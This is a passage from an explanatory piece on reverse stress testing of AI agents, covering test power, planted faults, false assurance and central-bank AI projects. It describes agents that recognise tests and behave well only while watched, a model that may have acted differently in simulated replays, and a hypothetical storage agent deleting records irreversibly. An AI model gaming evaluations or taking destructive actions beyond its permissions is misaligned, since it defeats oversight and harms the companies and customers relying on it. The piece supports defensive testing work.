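The value of a clean result depends on the test's power, which here means the chance that the test would reveal the scenario if the system could produce it. Imagine 1,000 agents like the storage agent, of which 100 can produce the scenario. A test with a power of 60% reveals 60 of them and misses 40. The other 900 agents also get a clean result, so 40 of the 940 agents with clean results are dangerous, or about 4.3%. With a power of 95%, the test misses only five, and the figure falls to 5 in 905, or about 0.6%. In general, if *π* is the chance before the test that the system can produce the scenario, and *d* is the power, then:

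$$P(\text{can produce it} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}$$

This assumes that the test never reports a scenario that the system can't produce. The result also depends on the starting estimate:

| Chance before the test | After a clean result, power 60% | After a clean result, power 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 29% | 4.8% |

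Experts who disagree about the first column will also disagree about the others, but they can still agree on the power, *d*, which determines how much each of them should revise their odds. A clean result multiplies the odds of danger by 1 − *d*, so a power of 60% cuts everyone's odds to 40% of what they were. Testers should therefore report the power as well as any final probability.

A second clean test of the same power would reduce the 4.3% to about 1.7%, but only if it could catch what the first one missed. If both tests use a simulator that can't empty the bin, the second adds no evidence about expert B's scenario.

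Power also depends on how often the system would produce the scenario, so a report that a test has "95% power" is incomplete without the rate it applies to. For a catastrophe that occurs at the storage agent's rate of 0.078%, about 1,200 random runs give 60% power and 3,800 give 95%. For a catastrophe that occurs once in 20,000 runs, 3,800 runs give only 17%.

These figures assume that the simulator and the features work. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the simulator can show the scenario, a 95% chance that the runs then reach it, and a 90% chance that the features then register it. The test's power is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 68%. Of the 100 dangerous agents, the test misses 20 because of the simulator, about 4 because of too few runs and about 8 because of the features. The chance of danger after a clean result is then 3.4%, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 3.0%. The tester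 would do better to spend the remaining budget on the simulator.

### Measuring the power with planted faults

The 80% and 90% in that example are guesses, and a tester who designed the simulator may guess too high. Uncertainty about the power makes a clean result less reassuring. If the power is equally likely to be 95% or 20%, the test misses 42.5 of the 100 dangerous agents on average, and the chance of danger after a clean result is 4.5%, slightly higher than if the power were known to be 60%.

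Testers can measure power by planting faults. They make copies of the agent that are known to produce the scenario, for example by training one to empty the bin whenever space runs short, and have a separate team run the full test without knowing which copies are faulty. If the team detects 12 of 20 faulty copies, the estimated power is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. If the real agent had a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test, a clean result would then lower that chance to between 2.1% and 6.6%. Detecting all 20 faulty copies would show with 95% confidence only that the power is at least 86%, and showing that it is at least 95% would take 59 detections out of 59.

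The batch should also include copies that can't produce the scenario, such as agents with no permission to delete anything. If the test reports a catastrophe for one of those, the test is faulty.

One weakness of planted faults is that people tend to plant ones they know how to find. A copy that destroys the records whenever a folder has a certain name is probably easier to catch than an agent that does so only after a long chain of small misunderstandings. Testers can reduce this problem by asking outsiders to design the faults, varying how often the faults trigger, and reporting the power separately for each kind. The measured power still applies only to faults like the planted ones.

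### When the scenario is covered

A covered scenario may be a real danger, or it may be a false alarm because the simulator showed something impossible or the scenario's region is so wide that it includes harmless runs. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agents can produce the scenario, and that the test flags 60% of them but also flags 20% of the agents that can't. It then flags 60 dangerous agents and 180 harmless ones, so a flagged agent has only a 25% chance of being dangerous. If the test flagged 1% of the harmless agents instead, the chance would be 87%.

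The tester first reads the trajectories and shows some to the experts who wrote the scenario, who should quickly recognise a harmless clean-up. The tester then looks for events that break the storage system's rules and repeats the remaining runs on the disposable copy described in the previous section.

Even if the agent destroys the invented records on that copy, the tester has to find out whether the conditions would arise in use. A model that suspects a simulation may do things it would avoid in reality, as GPT-6 Astra may have done in the UK AI Security Institute's replays. An absurd combination of faults is also hard to interpret because it can mean either that the system is robust or that the model is poor, as the European Central Bank found with its banks' severe scenarios.

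Stress tests are better at finding weaknesses than at giving guarantees, as Google DeepMind stated in its 2025 paper on AGI safety. Planting faults partly addresses this limitation because it lets testers quantify how much they can trust a clean result, but the figure is a probability and depends on the faults they chose.

### Catastrophes that no expert thought of

In a test built on expert scenarios, experts have to name each disaster but not its causes, which the backward search can find. The test still misses disasters that no expert imagines. For example, if nobody thinks of the agent emailing the records to a stranger, searching backward from deleted files won't reveal it.

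A method that ecologists use to count animals can roughly estimate how many catastrophes are missing from experts' lists. Suppose one panel of experts lists 20 catastrophes and a second panel, working separately, lists 15, of which 10 are also on the first list. The second panel found half of the first panel's catastrophes. If it also found half of all catastrophes, there are 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because experts with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

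Experts can also be wrong about what AI systems can do. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, acknowledged that advances in AI models' ability to find security flaws had surprised the Bank that spring. A scenario that experts rejected as beyond any model's ability could become possible within months, so testers should keep rejected scenarios and review them with each new model. Testers can also show experts the strangest recorded runs, including those outside every scenario region, and ask whether any suggest a disaster missing from the list.

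### Whether extreme scenarios get too much attention

Another objection is that vivid disasters draw money and attention away from ordinary failures. Suppose the company uses the storage agent 10,000 times a year. If the agent deletes a live file by mistake in 9% of runs, and each mistake costs £200 to fix, the mistakes cost £180,000 a year. A £50 million catastrophe that happens once in 100,000 runs has an expected cost of £5 million a year, which easily justifies the attention. If it happens once in ten million runs, the expected cost is £50,000 a year, and the company would save more by fixing the everyday mistakes.

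The objection is therefore right about tests that report only whether a scenario is covered. A full reverse stress test also estimates the rate, but for very rare events the estimate may be uncertain by a factor of 100, which is as large as the difference between these two cases. The size of a single loss matters as well as the expected cost, because the company can absorb £180,000 every year, but losing £50 million at once might bankrupt it.

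### False assurance

The most serious practical objection is that a clean result may make people less careful. In the example above, a clean result from a test with 60% power lowered the probability that the agent is dangerous from 10% to 4.3%. If the company then removes human supervision, and this makes a dangerous agent three times as likely to cause a catastrophe, the overall risk is more than a quarter higher than before the test. The result applies only to the agent with the permissions and supervision it had during the test, so any change to them calls for a new test.

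Nagaraj and Lee warn that an agent that recognises tests can pass the ones that decide whether to deploy it and then fail in use. If half of the dangerous agents would notice the test and behave well, the test's power to detect danger can't exceed 50%, and a clean result can't lower a 10% chance of danger below 5.3%. Ordinary planted faults don't measure this effect, so some of the faulty copies should misbehave only when they see no sign of a test. Nagaraj and Lee also recommend realistic tests that developers haven't seen in advance.

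Nagaraj and Lee borrow another safeguard from bank supervision, called effective challenge. The people who check a model need the skill to find its flaws, a reason to look for them, and enough influence to act on what they find. For an AI agent, that influence includes the authority to stop its release. Nagaraj and Lee would also have companies revalidate an agent whenever the underlying model changes, even for a routine update from the supplier.

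A company can guard against false assurance by deciding before the test what a clean result would permit. For example, it might agree that a clean result from a test with a measured power of 60% can justify a supervised trial but not unsupervised use. Deciding in advance is better than not testing at all, which would also avoid false assurance but would leave the company relying on its original estimate of the risk, with even less evidence.

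### Why an AI agent has no counterpart to capital

A bank that dislikes the result of a reverse stress test can raise more capital. With another £2 billion, the bank in the opening example would survive any loss below £10 billion instead of £8 billion. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, argue that the owner of an AI agent has no equivalent option.

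They give three reasons. Capital and losses are both measured in money, but an agent can cause several kinds of harm at once, and there is no agreed way to weigh a leaked customer record against a breach of the rules. A pound of capital also covers a pound of loss wherever it arises, while each of an agent's safeguards protects against particular harms, so extra human reviewers can't make up for a missing backup. Finally, later income can make up for a financial loss, whereas no one can recall a dataset once it has leaked.

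Nagaraj and Lee turn the last point into a theorem about expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose that a catastrophe has probability *p* and costs at least *θ*, and that the company limits its average loss in the worst 1 − *τ* of cases. Without prevention, however much the company spends on review and recovery:

$$\text{expected shortfall} \ge \theta \min\left\{1, \frac{p}{1-\tau}\right\}$$

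In their example, the catastrophe happens in about 0.59% of episodes and costs at least $50,000, and the company measures its average loss over the worst 1% of episodes. Catastrophes make up about 59% of those episodes, so the average loss is at least about $29,500, while the company's limit is $2,500. Since review and recovery can't bring the loss below the limit, the company has to make the catastrophic action less likely or impossible, for instance by withholding a permission or sending irreversible actions through a separate system with its own authorisation.

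The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that review can't stop the irreversible action and recovery can't undo it. The proof also assumes that total harm is the sum of the individual harms, that other kinds of harm shrink towards zero as the company spends more on review and recovery, and that the company considers a finite list of possible attack patterns. All the numbers are illustrative.

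Nagaraj and Lee accept that the first assumption has to be defended for each system. If reviewers catch a fraction *q* of catastrophic actions, the bound falls in proportion to 1 − *q*. In their simulation, where many catastrophes cost far more than $50,000, the expected shortfall without prevention was about $148,000. Reviewers would have to catch more than 98% of catastrophic actions to bring that below $2,500. This is demanding, but possible for an agent that takes few such actions and waits for approval each time.

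In the storage agent example, the right safeguard depends on the details of the scenario. In expert A's scenario, the deletion becomes permanent only because the recycle bin empties after 48 hours and nobody checks for 64 hours. If the provider kept deleted files for 30 days, the company would recover everything on Monday morning, so a recovery measure is enough. In expert B's scenario, the agent empties the bin itself, so a longer retention period wouldn't help. The company would have to take away the agent's permission to empty the bin or keep a backup that the agent can't reach. Anyone who finds a covered scenario should therefore ask when the harm becomes irreversible and whether someone could step in before then.

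Preventing a scenario by removing permissions also reduces the work an agent can do. If the storage agent can never empty the bin, someone else has to do it when space runs out. A company can justify such a restriction more easily for a scenario it has reproduced on real software than for one that appears only in a simulator.

The same theory suggests that testing one agent can understate the danger to a whole industry. If 100 companies use storage agents built on the same model, one flaw can make them all lose records at once, and adding more companies doesn't spread the risk. Nagaraj and Lee find that even agents built on different models can start to fail together if they rely more heavily on one another's behaviour under stress.

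### Testing banks against AI, and testing AI itself

The Bank of England has several projects on AI and financial stability, most of which test institutions rather than AI systems. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, April 2026) answers a call from Parliament's Treasury Committee for AI-specific stress tests. The letter describes scenario analysis of how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets. It also states that the Bank is working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests.

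The most concrete plan is for 2027. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank confirmed in November that its next Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models. The test will examine how firms and the wider financial sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected these models' cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the following two years.

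The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page describes the programme as exploratory and voluntary for firms. The 2026 round concerns disruption at a cloud provider. In the 2027 test, AI will be part of the conditions, and the financial sector will be the system under test. As described, it is also a forward test, because firms start from a given scenario and work out its consequences. A bank could do well in it and still have an AI agent that destroys customer records in circumstances nobody has tested.

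The two kinds of test can still inform each other, because an institution's ability to recover determines which of an agent's actions are irreversible. If an agent wipes a bank's payment system, the result is an outage if the bank has shown that it can rebuild the system within a day, but the same action might be fatal to a bank that can't. Breeden asks whether firms need stronger recovery options, such as separate backup systems or arrangements for one institution to take over another's basic functions. These would work a little like capital, but only against lost services, because they couldn't recover leaked data.

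The Bank of England is considering turmoil caused by AI as one option for its next system-wide scenario, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. The Bank had not made a decision by October.

One project does study the behaviour of AI systems themselves. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is running it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announced a simulated financial market in which agents based on language models act as portfolio managers. The plan includes comparing these agents with simpler rule-based ones, finding out what makes them act alike, and examining whether they amplify market stress.

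The aims in that outline don't include starting from a chosen disaster and working backward. The central banks could add such a test by fixing an end state, such as a 20% fall in share prices within a day, and searching for the news, agent designs and instructions most likely to produce it. They would then need to check whether the simulated market responds to a wave of selling as a real one would, because if it had too few buyers, ordinary caution among the agents would cause a crash.
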